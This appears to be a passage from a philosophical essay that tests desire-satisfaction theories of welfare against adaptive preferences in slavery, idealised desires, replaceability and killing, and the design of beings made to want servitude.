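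The most direct testimony in Jorati's paper comes from Jupiter Hammon, an enslaved poet in New York, who wrote in 1787, "I do not wish to be free." He explained that people who had grown up as slaves would hardly know how to look after themselves, but said he would be glad if others, especially the young, were free. Jorati is also unsure whether he meant it or was being strategic. The French philosophers Denis Diderot and Jean-Joseph de Pechméja had written that slaves were deceitful because "one does not owe the truth to one's tyrants". If that is right, what slaves told their owners about being happy is nearly worthless as evidence.

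Some writers accused enslavers of deliberately damaging minds. Olaudah Equiano, who had been a slave, said that enslavers thought it necessary to keep slaves ignorant. In a play by Olympe de Gouges, an enslaved man says that he and the others would throw off the yoke if they understood what the planters had done to them. This conflicts with Elster's doubts about manipulation less than it might seem to, because slaveholders could keep people from learning to read even if they could not make anyone love slavery. They would have had little reason to do so if they had believed that their slaves were content.

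Enslaved people's attempts to escape and their actions after emancipation don't suggest contentment either. Some individuals had surely given up hope, and a few may have stopped wanting to be free. But it is hard to believe that this was ever usual among enslaved people in America, so the objection has to rest mainly on what *could* happen.

### The slave who has learned to want slavery

In *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972), the American philosopher Michael Tooley directly addresses the possibility that people have come to want their own subjection. He begins by arguing that to say you have a right to something means roughly that if you want it, other people have an obligation, though not always an overriding one, not to deprive you of it. This explains why I don't violate your rights if I destroy your vase at your request.

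Tooley then notices cases that don't fit. One is a person who is enslaved only after someone has conditioned him to desire a life of slavery. He doesn't want to be free, but it seems clear that his enslavers violate his right to freedom. Tooley therefore adds a proviso. You can violate someone's right to a thing if they want it, and also if they would now want it were it not for one of three conditions:

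- they are emotionally unbalanced;
- they are temporarily unconscious;
- someone has conditioned them to want not to have it.

Tooley says the proviso's exact wording is unclear. It also covers less than it seems to. It applies to people who were conditioned, but not to someone who stopped wanting freedom on her own because she saw no hope of it. It also depends on what the conditioned man would want if he hadn't been conditioned. We can answer that if he used to want freedom. But if he was born into slavery, he may have no earlier desires to go by, and a different upbringing would have shaped his desires too.

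The proviso also needs a reason for treating different upbringings differently. Parents in free societies teach their children to value independence. Some of those children might otherwise have been happy to let someone else run their lives, but nobody thinks we wrong them by leaving them without a master. The obvious explanation is that freedom is worth wanting and slavery isn't, but a desire account can't simply assume that.

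Tooley also holds that people can have a right only to things they have the concepts to desire. Anyone who lives among free people will have the concept of not being a slave. But a community raised in complete ignorance of freedom would apparently have no right to it, which brings back the original problem in a more extreme form.

### Bad options and real desires

The American philosopher H. E. Baber argues that most supposed examples of adaptive preference are not adaptive preferences. Jayamma works at the kiln because the alternative is worse. Suppose she wants fairly paid work with strength 9, wants to work at the kiln with strength 4, and has no desire to be idle. If she can only work at the kiln or be idle, she will choose the kiln. An observer who looks only at her choice will see a satisfied preference and miss her much stronger desire for fairly paid work, which is still thwarted.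 Preference utilitarians can explain why she is badly off, and they have good reason to get her better work.

Hammon's case fits this well. He compared slavery with being turned out late in life with no means of support, and never said he would refuse freedom with a pension. The case of the Camaicans, who tried to become slaves in order to eat, fits too.

Baber also claims that people who really do acquire a taste for conditions others think bad are typically better off getting what they now want. On Baber's view, if they are badly off, it is because they can't get something they would like even more. This seems right for an elderly widow who has grown fond of a very plain life. Taking that life away for her own good would probably make her miserable.

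Baber's reply deals with most of the real cases in this debate, but it assumes that people already prefer the better option to what they have. Some of the women Nussbaum writes about may never have considered it. A theory that counts what they would want if they knew about it is different from one that counts what they actually want. Baber's reply also doesn't cover the thoroughly conditioned slave, who would turn down a better life even if somebody explained it to him.

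Even here, desire theorists can point to the many other desires that slavery thwarts. Training a child not to mind hunger, whippings or the sale of her own children would be far harder than training her not to care about freedom. But this reply doesn't cover the case of a gentle master with a contented slave.

### Does it matter how a desire began?

Dale Dorsey, an American philosopher, has called adaptive preferences a "red herring". He argues that a preference's adaptive origin is not what makes it suspect. People constantly adapt to their options, and usually nobody objects. A footballer who loses the use of her legs may take up chess and come to love it more than she loved football. Most people learn to appreciate the person who agreed to marry them above others they once admired. If adaptation were enough to discredit a desire, we would have to ignore a large part of what makes many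 lives go well.

This is persuasive. The chess player and the contented slave may have adapted in the same way, so something else must distinguish them. If we say that chess is a good thing to want and slavery isn't, we are judging desires by a standard that doesn't come from desires.

The philosopher David Enoch suggested in 2020 that a preference is not autonomous if injustice played the right kind of part in causing it. This distinguishes the slave, whom other people deprived of his options, from the footballer, who lost hers in an accident. But like Rawls's test for the slaveholder's gains, Enoch's account presupposes that slavery is unjust, so it can't explain why.

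*Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020) defends the view that things are good for people because of their own attitudes. Most philosophers who hold this view count only the attitudes people would have in ideal conditions, partly because of adaptive preferences. The paper argues against using autonomy, or any other ideal condition, to erase or replace people's actual attitudes.

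Rosa Terlazzo reaches a more qualified conclusion in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2018). She draws on the idea of a transformative experience, one that changes what a person cares about so deeply that it gives them a new point of view. Suppose a girl with many interests grows up in a household that teaches her to live only for her husband. Terlazzo thinks that, as a woman, she may be better off with the life she now wants than with one she would find empty, even though she might have been better off if she had grown up to want something else.

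This fits how we respond to such people, since we can regret the woman's upbringing without thinking we would help her by breaking up her marriage. It also lets a desire theorist say that the wrong lies in what people did to her as a girl. That answer works best if she already had ambitions that they thwarted. It works less well for a child whose training began before she wanted much, and not at all for a being whose makers designed it from the start to want to serve.

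### When other people decide what someone really wants

The history of slavery also shows the danger of refusing to take people's desires at face value. Once abolitionists had argued that slavery damaged the mind, others used the same idea to put off abolition. Jorati gives several examples. Benjamin Rush, a signatory of the Declaration of Independence, had called slavery "foreign to the human mind", but he proposed that people it had made unfit for freedom should remain slaves for the good of society. The Marquis de Condorcet thought that sudden freedom would reduce slaves to misery. Jefferson compared freeing slaves to abandoning children. An anonymous pamphlet of 1795 recommended taking slaves away from their masters but placing them under temporary guardians.

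Some of these men sincerely wanted slavery to end. But on their theory, slavery had impaired an enslaved person's judgement, so his wish to be free right away need not be decisive. The same theory would let them dismiss him if he said he was content. Khader's worry about calling deprived people non-autonomous applies here, because those with the least power are most likely to have their wishes overruled.

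We can doubt what people say without overruling them. If we suspect that a woman says she is content because she has no alternative, we can give her one and see what she does. This also fits Elster's simpler sign, since her wish to stay means more once she is free to go. Giving her an alternative does little harm if she was content all along, whereas wrongly assuming she is content could leave her unfree for life. A utilitarian can therefore treat a wish to be free as strong evidence and a lack of complaint as weak evidence, without claiming to know her mind better than she does.

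This is a sound policy for almost any actual case of oppression. It can't settle the imaginary case, because a slave who had been trained thoroughly enough would keep working even if he were free to leave. We would then know what he wanted, and there would be no reason left to call his slavery wrong under a theory that counts only his present desires.

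## Should only well-informed desires count?

Suppose Clara grew up in a remote house whose owners taught her from infancy that her purpose was to serve them. They don't pay her or let her leave, but she has never met anyone who lives differently, and she wants to go on serving. If only her current desires count, her servitude thwarts very little of what she wants. The most common fix is to count her idealised desires instead, meaning those she would have if she were informed, rational or free of distorting influences.

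We have everyday reasons to look past what people now want. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Sobel also imagines having no desire for pineapple but loving it after one taste. Clara, similarly, might have no desire for freedom but love it once she experienced it.

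### Three versions

In the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, Harsanyi distinguishes manifest preferences from true ones. Manifest preferences are those a person's behaviour reveals, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or emotions that hinder rational choice. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi counts only true preferences, and in a further step he excludes antisocial ones.

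Clara lacks an obviously relevant fact, that other people live without masters. If she learned it, she would probably want wages and the right to leave. But suppose the thought of leaving fills her with guilt. Harsanyi's test removes the guilt if it is an emotion that hinders rational choice, and then she wants to go. But if the guilt is part of her conscience, she may want to stay. It is also hard to tell how strongly she would want to go. Harsanyi takes the risks people run as evidence of strength, as when someone risks death escaping a despotic government to get a university education, but Clara runs no risks for a freedom she has never heard of. Harsanyi admits that we often know even less about people's true preferences than about their manifest ones.

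The American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a different test, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that it means repeatedly confronting a desire with relevant information, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. A desire is rational if it would survive this process, and otherwise irrational. Brandt allows only facts and logic, which excludes anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation.

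We could therefore show Clara every morning how free women in the nearest town spend their wages, but we couldn't tell her that she deserves better. Her desire to serve might fade. But Brandt recognised that some desires resist any amount of exposure because people learned them so firmly when young, and he wrote, "By my definition these qualify as rational." So if Clara's owners trained her early and thoroughly enough, her desire to serve is rational by his definition.

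Sennett objects that an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family and job would also have a rational desire to drink. He suggests a third category, non-rational desires, for those that exposure to facts neither weakens nor strengthens. Clara's desire to serve would then no longer be classed as rational, but we would still need to decide whether to count it.

Peter Railton's version, in *Moral Realism* (1986), relies on advice. He imagines giving an ordinary person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited imagination, and flawless reasoning about how to achieve his ends. He calls this idealized person A+. On his account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual situation. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse.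 Lonnie-Plus knows this, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

Railton appeals to A+'s advice because what A+ wants for himself may be no use to A. For example, A+ doesn't want more information because he already has it all, but he may well want A to have more. Clara-Plus might long for a musical career that Clara is forty years too late to begin. Clara-Plus's advice has to take account of Clara's existing tastes and her ability to acquire new ones. If Clara is twenty, Clara-Plus would probably want her to want to leave. If Clara is seventy and terrified of strangers, the advice might be to stay and ask for wages and a warmer room.

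It might also be to stay as she is. Railton warns against wishful thinking on this point, since some people may be "put together" so that unattractive things are essential to their flourishing. (As Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, notes, Railton denied that he was defining welfare exactly, though many philosophers use his account that way.)

### Can one mind hold that much information?

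To give good advice, Clara-Plus must know what both service and independence are like from the inside. Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that this approach is unworkable. In a forum summary of that paper in *Against utilitarianism*, gwern describes two ways an advisor might learn about many lives. A "serial" advisor experiences them one after another and remembers the earlier ones. An "amnesia" advisor forgets each life before starting the next and recovers the memories at the end.

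Neither the serial advisor nor the amnesia advisor works well for Clara. Part of her experience of service is that she has never known another life. A serial advisor who has spent forty years free can't experience service as Clara does, and one who begins with service may find freedom more bewildering than other people do. The amnesia advisor avoids this problem but ends up with two sets of memories, each including a view of the other life, and has to decide which view to trust.

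Connie Rosati argues that full information may leave nobody to make the choice. Norlin (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, a review of Rosati's article of the same name, describes a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. This choice differs from one between licorice and peach ice cream because fully appreciating either life normally requires already being a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer one.

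Railton anticipated some of this. He conceded that an advisor may be psychologically unable to set aside her own desires, and that informing people may disturb the desires we want to discover, much as asking people about their preferences can change those preferences. He suggested that we might work out what a fully informed person would want by changing their beliefs a few at a time. But this gives a single answer only if the order of the changes doesn't matter, which Railton called a big "if". The serial advisor's difficulty is a reason to think it does.

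Other replies set a lower standard for the advisor. According to gwern, Sobel's argument fails if the advisor is allowed to make mistakes. Stephen Campbell, whom gwern also discusses, thinks a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise. A commenter on the summary adds that if informed versions of you would disagree about which of two lives to recommend, perhaps neither life is better. These replies seem right for most choices, since we can tell that Lonnie should drink water without experiencing every possible career.

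Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to *full* information, and that we could instead ask what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. That makes the advisor easier to imagine, but it works badly for Clara. Her owners partly controlled what she became capable of knowing, and they would have strengthened their own case by never teaching her to read.

### Whose desires are they?

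Rosati also argues that people may not care what their advisors want. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults and has no empathy. Her advisor must have empathy to understand how this makes the friends feel, and so may want her to stop. But the woman may be unmoved, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary version of her who loves chocolate wants her to.

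This is awkward for desire theorists because, according to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, they don't want to judge people's lives by goals completely alien to those people. Railton agreed, writing elsewhere that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to think that their good might fail to engage them at all.

He answers that people do care about informed advice. If you wonder whether something you want is really good for you, learning that you would still want it with full information reduces the worry, and learning that you wouldn't increases it. Norlin regards this as a question for psychologists. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu 1997) defends fully informed judgements against another of Rosati's arguments, that they ignore ideals that conflict with a person's current motives. Beaulieu replies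 that we can treat those ideals as part of what motivates the person. That would help someone who already dreams of independence, but Clara's only ideal may be to be a good servant.

Idealising causes a further problem for anyone who thinks that acts are wrong because they thwart desires. Clara would want freedom if she were informed, but she doesn't want it now, so her owners can't be thwarting that desire. One could say instead that an act is wrong if it thwarts what people would want if they were informed, but then one has to explain why desires that nobody has should matter, especially when they outweigh people's actual desires.

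### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch pressed this question in *Why Idealize?* (2005), using a comparison with a watch that Sobel quotes. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check your watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. But if the watch's reading made it the correct time, a weak battery wouldn't matter, because whatever the watch showed would be right.

In the same way, if things are good for Clara because she wants them, it is hard to see how her desires could be mistaken. Someone who insists on informing her first seems to think that there is already a right answer, and that informed desires detect it more reliably. Enoch concludes that people who think desires create value have a natural reason to count actual desires, but that doing so gives hopelessly wrong answers. Counting idealised desires gives better answers, but the only good reason for it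 assumes that desires detect value instead of creating it.

Enoch considers other reasons for idealising and rejects nearly all of them. He thinks it isn't enough that idealising gives the right answers, because many other possible theories would give the same ones. David Lewis had pointed out that we already trust our desires more when we are well acquainted with what we want. Enoch replies that we do so because we believe, perhaps falsely, that acquaintance helps us detect values that are really there. He makes one exception for a theorist who openly sets out to revise our ordinary idea of value, and who could therefore keep the practice without the belief.

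Sobel answers that we inform people so that their desires are about what the options are really like. To find out which ice cream you like best, you might cleanse your palate between flavours, vary their order and make sure you can't still taste toothpaste. These steps help you respond to the ice cream itself, and they don't assume that one flavour is better than the others. Sobel adds that anyone trying to rig a theory to get the answers they wanted would be unlikely to choose full information, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want. Enoch returned to the argument in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

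Sobel seems right about information. If Clara has never heard of wages, her lack of desire for them is weak evidence of how she would respond to having them. But the ice cream test doesn't change her tastes. Suppose she learned everything about free people's lives and still wanted to serve because of how her owners raised her. She would then be responding to what the options are really like, and Sobel's reason for idealising would not justify discounting her response.

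Railton's account has the same limit for a different reason. In his view, water is good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body, circumstances and tastes, not because Lonnie-Plus wants him to drink it. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus wants this, so the informed desire tracks facts about Lonnie rather than a separate realm of values. This is a good answer to Enoch in a case of dehydration, but it works less well for Clara, because the facts about her include the tastes her owners gave her.

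### Making do with actual desires

In *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, Mariqueo-Russell (2023) observes that defenders of desire theories usually respond to objections either by modifying the theory or by denying that the objections have any force. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) takes the second approach and argues that we don't need to idealise desires.

Suppose you are thirsty and want, with strength 5, to drink from a river that you don't know is polluted. If drinking makes you ill and thwarts later desires with a total strength of 20, the balance is 5 − 20 = −15, so the theory already implies that drinking is bad for you overall. Heathwood still thinks that quenching your thirst is good *in itself*. If you were going to die before any illness began, you would be better off having had the drink.

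Heathwood treats manipulated desires similarly. Someone who buys a gadget after watching a late-night advertisement will often stop wanting it by the time it arrives. On his theory, a desire is satisfied only if you still want the thing when you get it, so this purchase does the buyer no good. If the gadget still pleases them and they could afford it, Heathwood thinks that they are better off and that it is paternalistic to deny this because of how the desire arose. He argues that calling a brainwashed person's desire inauthentic can only mean that it conflicts with many of the person's other desires.

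This helps if Clara's training was incomplete. Heathwood points out that being bored necessarily involves wanting to do something else, so if scrubbing floors ever bores her, her work already thwarts a desire. But if her owners shaped all her desires to fit together, none of them conflicts with serving. By Heathwood's standard, more complete training would make her desire to serve less inauthentic.

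Heathwood can accept this more easily than someone who explains wrongness by thwarted desires. He is defending a theory of welfare, so he can say that Clara is well off even though her life lacks dignity and her owners acted wrongly. If acts are wrong only because they thwart desires, her lack of dignity counts against what her owners did only if someone wants her not to live that way.

Bruckner proposes the modest restriction that satisfying a desire benefits you only if you could explain what you see in its object. He imagines someone who wants to watch the sunset but can give no reason except that she was brought up to do it. Watching it does her no good unless she can find something appealing in it, such as the colours. If Clara can say only that she has always served, her desire doesn't count either. But she might say that she loves to see the silver shine and the children well fed,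 and her owners could have taught her to love those things.

In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) restricts the theory to desires for what genuinely attracts a person. You may let a friend have the last slice of pizza because you think it is selfless, even though the slice appeals to you far more than the thought of your friend eating it. In one sense you wanted to give it away, since you chose to, but your choice satisfied nothing that appealed to you, so Heathwood counts it as a sacrifice. He still rejects idealisation and counts desires that are not autonomous.

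This could make a large difference to Clara. In the invented figures below, serving fulfils her first desire and thwarts the other two.

| Clara's desire | Strength as shown by her choices | Strength of its appeal |
|---|---|---|
| To do her duty to the family | 9 | 1 |
| To sleep until she is rested | 3 | 5 |
| To see what lies beyond the gate | 2 | 6 |
| **Balance if she goes on serving** | **+4** | **−10** |

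Heathwood notes that choices may reveal only the order of people's desires, so it is doubtful that the first column can be treated as a sum. But anyone who judged by Clara's choices would think service suited her and miss how little it attracts her. Training people to obey is probably much easier than training them to enjoy obeying, so Heathwood's theory should imply that many people who seem willing to serve have thwarted desires.

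Suppose Clara's training was so complete that service delights her. On a desire-satisfaction account, there is then no thwarted desire to count as a harm. Suppose she can also explain what she loves about service, and would love it just as much after learning everything about other lives. If we count the desires she has, the people who profit from her service have decided what counts as good for her. If we instead count the desires she would have had with a better upbringing, then, as with Tooley's conditioned slave, the natural reason for calling that upbringing better is that freedom is worth having whether or not she wants it.

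## Can a wrong be avoided by changing, ending or replacing desires?

Clara's owners never had to overrule her, because they had made sure she wanted what they wanted. Anyone whose plans conflict with other people's desires can change the plans or try to change the desires. Suppose a company's desire to close a footpath has strength 20, and ten walkers each have a desire of strength 3 to keep it open. The company could close the path and drug the water supply so that the walkers stop caring, or even want the path closed.

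| What the company does | Balance of the desires people end up with | Balance of the desires people had beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the path open | +10 | +10 |
| Closes it | −10 | −10 |
| Closes it and removes the walkers' desire | +20 | −10 |
| Closes it and makes them want it closed | +50 | −10 |

If we count the desires people end up with, drugging the walkers is best. A defender of the desire account can reply that people strongly want nobody to drug them. This reply works even if the walkers never find out, because a desire can be thwarted without its owner knowing. But a thorough drug would remove that desire too, so the reply depends on counting the desires people had beforehand. If we count only those, we ignore desires that don't exist yet, including those of people not yet born.

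### Creating a desire in order to satisfy it

Derek Parfit imagined giving someone a drug whose only effect is to make her wake up every morning with a strong desire for more of it, which she can satisfy immediately. If each craving has strength 5 and she lives for another 40 years, she will satisfy 14,600 cravings with a total strength of 73,000. Few ambitions could match that total, but it is hard to believe that the drug does her any good. In Christoph Fehige's example, Kate takes a pill that makes her want the tree closest to Sydney Opera House to be red, and we paint it for her. It is not obvious that we have done her a favour.

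Rawls complained that someone who accepts a desire theory must be "ready to consider any new convictions and aims", and to give up attachments and loyalties, if doing so promises more satisfaction overall. A woman devoted to a losing political cause, for example, should try to care about stamp collecting instead. In 1989 the British political philosopher Brian Barry replied that Rawls had misread the theory by assuming that the aim is to have as many satisfied desires as possible. On Barry's reading, what is good is satisfying the wants I actually have, so I have no reason to swap them for easier ones.

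Barry's reading gives the right answer about Parfit's drug, but it needs adjusting. Once the woman is addicted, we do her good by letting her have the drug. A man of 25 who doesn't care whether he is comfortable at 70 still has reason to save, because he will care later. So we should probably count future desires as well as present ones, provided that they will exist whatever we do now. Under this condition, the woman's cravings don't count when someone is deciding whether to give her the first dose, but they do count once she is addicted.

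The adjusted rule still seems too strict in some cases. Heathwood points out that introducing a friend to a hobby they will come to love looks like a benefit, even though it creates the desire it satisfies. Barry could say that the friend already wanted enjoyable ways to spend the time. That explains most such cases, but not all. Someone who cares about almost nothing seems to be missing something, even if they don't want to care about more.

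### What killing does to desires

Killing a person ends all of their desires. If ending a desire were as good as satisfying it, a painless murder would not wrong the victim. Preference utilitarians answer that killing thwarts the victim's desire to go on living. Death doesn't end that desire harmlessly, because the desire wasn't conditional on the victim continuing to want to live.

McMahan clarifies this with Bernard Williams's distinction between conditional and categorical desires. Conditional desires, which usually include thirst, are ones whose satisfaction matters only if you are going to be alive. Categorical desires, such as a desire to see your children grow up, give you a reason to stay alive. Painless killing thwarts categorical desires but merely removes conditional ones.

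In *Taking Life*, an extract from *Practical Ethics*, Singer (2011) concludes that killing is worse for beings that are aware of themselves as existing over time. An animal that is conscious but has no idea of its future has no desires about what happens after it falls asleep. The philosopher Lori Gruen replied that such animals may be rarer than Singer suggests. A cow walking towards greener grass wants to get there, and killing her on the way thwarts that desire even if she has no concept of death. Singer accepts that awareness of the future comes in degrees, and that killing an animal like Gruen's cow is wrong, but less seriously so than killing a being with a longer view of its life.

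The view that killing is wrong because it prevents people from satisfying their desires later faces a further difficulty. Suzanne Uniacke, quoted in Zuolo's *What's the Point of Self-consciousness?* (2016), observes that on this view the strength of a desire counts against extinguishing it only if the desire would otherwise have been fulfilled. Suppose a man wants, with strength 50, to win a championship he will never win. Killing him before the final would prevent a frustration of strength 50. Most people have other desires that outweigh this, but it is strange that an ambition he will never achieve should count in favour of killing him at all.

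### People who do not want to live

In *Why Abortion is Immoral*, Marquis (1989) objects that it is seriously wrong to kill people who are asleep, unconscious, tired of life or suicidal, though they may have little or no desire to live. He argues that killing is wrong because it deprives the victim of a valuable future, and that abortion is wrong because a foetus normally has such a future. David Boonin, who defends abortion, tries to show that a desire account can also explain why killing these people is wrong.

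Boonin replies that people have what he calls dispositional desires even when they are not thinking about them, so someone who is asleep or in a temporary coma still wants to live a long life. For people who want to die, he turns to idealised desires. He says that Hans, a teenager who wants to die because his girlfriend has left him, has an ideal desire to live.

A newborn baby is a harder case, because it has no idea of a future. But it does want things, such as to be warm, and Boonin thinks it would want its future if it understood what that future held. According to *A Defense of Abortion*, a review of Boonin's book of the same name, he holds that we cannot attribute desires of any kind to a being that has no actual desires. A foetus has none until about the 25th week, when organised activity begins in its cerebral cortex. So Boonin can hold that a newborn has a right to life but an early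 foetus doesn't.

In *Pro-Choicers' Persistent Infant Problem*, a guest post for the campaign group Secular Pro-Life, Hyun (2022) imagines a baby, Alice, born in a coma because of a brain injury. She has never been conscious but will recover fully within weeks. She has no actual desires, so Boonin's view implies that she has no basic moral rights. Yet a doctor could surely use lethal force against someone who attacked her in the delivery room, if there were no other way to save her. Hyun expects Boonin to say that this begs the question, because Alice is so similar to an early foetus. But people can be confident about Alice while undecided about foetuses, so her case does seem to be some evidence against Boonin's view.

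Beckwith, in *Defending Abortion Philosophically*, raises the same problem for adults. Bob and Stuart are both in comas that will last nine months. Stuart will wake with his memories and abilities intact, but Bob has lost his forever and will have to learn everything again, as a baby does. Boonin accepts that, on his view, someone in Bob's position does not have the same right to life as you or me, but he denies that critics can simply assume killing him would be seriously wrong. Beckwith thinks the difference between the two men is morally irrelevant. That goes too far, since in one sense Bob has already lost most of what he had, though few people would say that his doctors may kill him.

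Boonin's account of newborns also depends on more than desire. A baby who understood the decades ahead of it would have a mind very unlike a baby's, so it is hard to say whose desire we are consulting. Cows want things too, but Boonin says they don't have the same claim because a baby's brain has a potential that a cow's brain lacks. This comes close to Marquis's view that the future itself is what matters. McMahan suggests a compromise in which the strength of an individual's interest in living depends on both how good its future would be and how strongly its present mind is connected to its future one, so a newborn's interest is real but weak. This avoids the problem of the fully informed baby, but it explains the baby's interest without appealing to anything the baby wants.

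Marquis's deeper objection is that we want to live because life contains good things, and those things aren't good merely because we want to live. If they were, we could remove what is bad about dying young by altering people's desires, which he calls absurd. If only a victim's desires at the moment of death count, a poisoner could make his murder much less serious by first giving her a pill that makes her indifferent to death.

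The desire account handles the poisoner case fairly well. When the victim swallowed the pill, she wanted to live, and not just for as long as that desire lasted, so the poisoner's plan thwarted a desire she had then. But this answer doesn't cover someone who never wanted to live, for instance because other people designed her not to.

### Replacing one person with another

The essayist Leslie Stephen wrote in 1896 that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon". Farmers kill pigs, but they also breed new ones that would not otherwise have lived. Singer calls this the replaceability argument: killing an animal painlessly can be acceptable if another animal with an equally pleasant life takes its place. Singer notes that the argument does not support factory farming, where the animals' lives seem to be more of a burden than a benefit to them. He is also willing to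 apply it to human beings at a similar mental level, including newborn babies, but not to people who want to go on living.

Preference utilitarians already allow other people's desires to outweigh someone's desire to live. In his review of the first edition of *Practical Ethics*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why new desires created to replace that desire could not outweigh it too.

Suppose Ruth's desire to go on living has strength 100. If she lives, the balance is +100. If we kill her and create one person with an equally strong and satisfied desire to live, the balance is −100 + 100 = 0, so it is better to let Ruth live. But if killing her would let us create three such people, the balance is −100 + 300 = +200, and a maximiser must recommend killing her.

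Singer could avoid this by counting only the desires of beings who will exist whatever we do. In the first edition he tentatively suggested applying that rule to self-conscious beings and counting total pleasure for the rest. *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (1995) says he dropped the suggestion in the second edition because he thought preference utilitarianism alone could separate the two groups.

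His reason for not ignoring possible people comes from Parfit. A pregnant woman learns that her foetus has a defect that will make the child's life much worse, though still worth living, and that a harmless pill would cure it. Another woman learns that any child she conceives now will have the same defect, but that if she waits three months her child will be healthy. Most people think the first woman should take the pill and the second should wait. But if the second woman doesn't wait, her child can't complain, because waiting would have produced a different child. To explain why she should wait, we seem to need to consider the life of a child who may never exist.

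Singer therefore answers Hart with what he calls the debit view. Creating a desire is like entering a debt in a ledger, and satisfying the desire only cancels the debt. We don't make people thirsty so that we can give them water. We may take a walk to work up an appetite for dinner, but only because we already want to enjoy eating with a good appetite. On this view, creating three contented people adds no credit to the ledger, so it can't make up for the 100 that Ruth loses. The second woman should wait because the child she would have now is likely to have more unsatisfied desires than one she would have later.

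Fehige defends a similar view, which he calls antifrustrationism. It holds that a frustrated desire is bad for the person who has it, but a satisfied desire is no better than having no desire. The table compares this view with the two other rules, assuming that nobody else is affected.

| Which desires count | Give someone Parfit's drug and supply it | Kill Ruth and create three contented people | Have a child whose every desire will be thwarted | Have a child who will get nearly everything it wants |
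|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, with satisfaction as a gain | good | good | bad | good |
| Only those that will exist whatever we do | neutral | bad | neutral | neutral |
| All, but only frustration matters | neutral | bad | bad | slightly bad |

Each rule gives at least one answer that is hard to accept. Antifrustrationism gives the best answers in the middle columns, but it implies that it would have been better if none of us had been born, because nobody gets everything they want. Suppose a child will have desires with a total strength of 1,000, and all but 10 will be satisfied. On the first rule this life has a balance of +980, but antifrustrationists count it as −10. Fehige accepts this conclusion. Singer doesn't, and tries to avoid it by appealing to the second kind of value, which doesn't depend on anyone's preferences and which he also uses to object to killing animals. On this view,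 a universe full of love, friendship and discovery is better than one with no conscious life, even if the people in it have some unsatisfied desires.

### McMahan's objections

McMahan argues that this combination fails. If enough of the second kind of value can outweigh frustrated desires, so that having children is permissible, then enough of it can also outweigh Ruth's desire to live, and Ruth is replaceable. If no amount of it can outweigh a frustrated desire, Ruth is not replaceable, but having children is wrong again. Singer needs the second value to be strong enough to justify births but too weak to justify killing. Weighing amounts of value can't guarantee this, because we can always imagine more replacements.

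Singer partly concedes this. In replies to his commentators, he says that on the debit view, a new life as good as Ruth's can't make up for killing her, but that the view leaves open whether killing one being could be justified by replacing it with another whose life is *much* better. This is a large concession because Singer set out to explain why persons are not replaceable.

McMahan also rejects the debit view. We begin to exist with no desires, and if satisfying each new desire only returned us to neutral, nobody could do better than neutral by getting what they want. The view fits thirst but not the desire to write a novel or bring up a child. People who have achieved one ambition generally need another if their lives are to keep going well. Singer might say that new desires are good only because they serve an older one, such as the desire to go on having a good life. McMahan asks what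 a good life could consist of, on the debit view, except satisfying desires one already has. He also quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that to lack some of the things you want is "an indispensable part of happiness".

McMahan's objection that nobody could do better than neutral is strong for anyone except Fehige, who already believes that nobody can. *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* identifies a related weakness in Singer's examples. Singer says that creating and satisfying a desire is worthwhile if the whole experience is desirable. He seems to be counting pleasure here, and the remark is hard to reconcile with the ledger.

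Even Parfit's example of the two women may not support Singer's case for replacing animals. As McMahan points out, one child will exist whichever choice the second woman makes, whereas replacement means creating an additional individual. Suppose we can either save a woman of 20, who will then live to 80, or create a new person who will live to 60. Both choices provide 60 years of good life, but hardly anyone would think we have equally strong reasons for them.

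McMahan concludes that whether a utilitarian counts desires or pleasures matters little compared with whether the theory gives us reason to create people for the sake of the good in their lives. If it does, creating enough new people would justify killing Ruth. McMahan thinks only a constraint against killing, which doesn't come from adding up benefits, can rule this out in practice.

### Designing someone to want to serve

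Beckwith imagines a slave owner who has begun to doubt whether it is right to indoctrinate people. When one of his slaves is pregnant, he hires a scientist to alter the foetus's brain, before it has any desires, so that the child will never be able to want liberty. Nobody has thwarted a desire for liberty, because the child never had one. Beckwith thinks the scientist has still violated the child's rights, and it is difficult to disagree.

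In that case there was at least a foetus that would otherwise have grown into someone who wanted to be free. In *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007), the philosopher Steve Petersen considers beings who have no such alternative. He defends using robots with human-level intelligence for unpaid work, and in particular designing them to want to do it. He argues that few ethical theories can easily explain why it would be wrong to design even human beings this way.

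Suppose engineers build a being with a mind as rich as ours that loves doing laundry, and give it plenty of laundry to do. It can't complain that they should have made it love freedom, because that would have been a different being. It didn't choose its desires, but we didn't choose many of ours either, since they came from evolution and upbringing. If satisfaction counts as a gain, building one such being is good and building a million is better. If only frustration matters, building it is harmless as long as it always has laundry to do. The engineers do nothing wrong under any of the three rules in the table.

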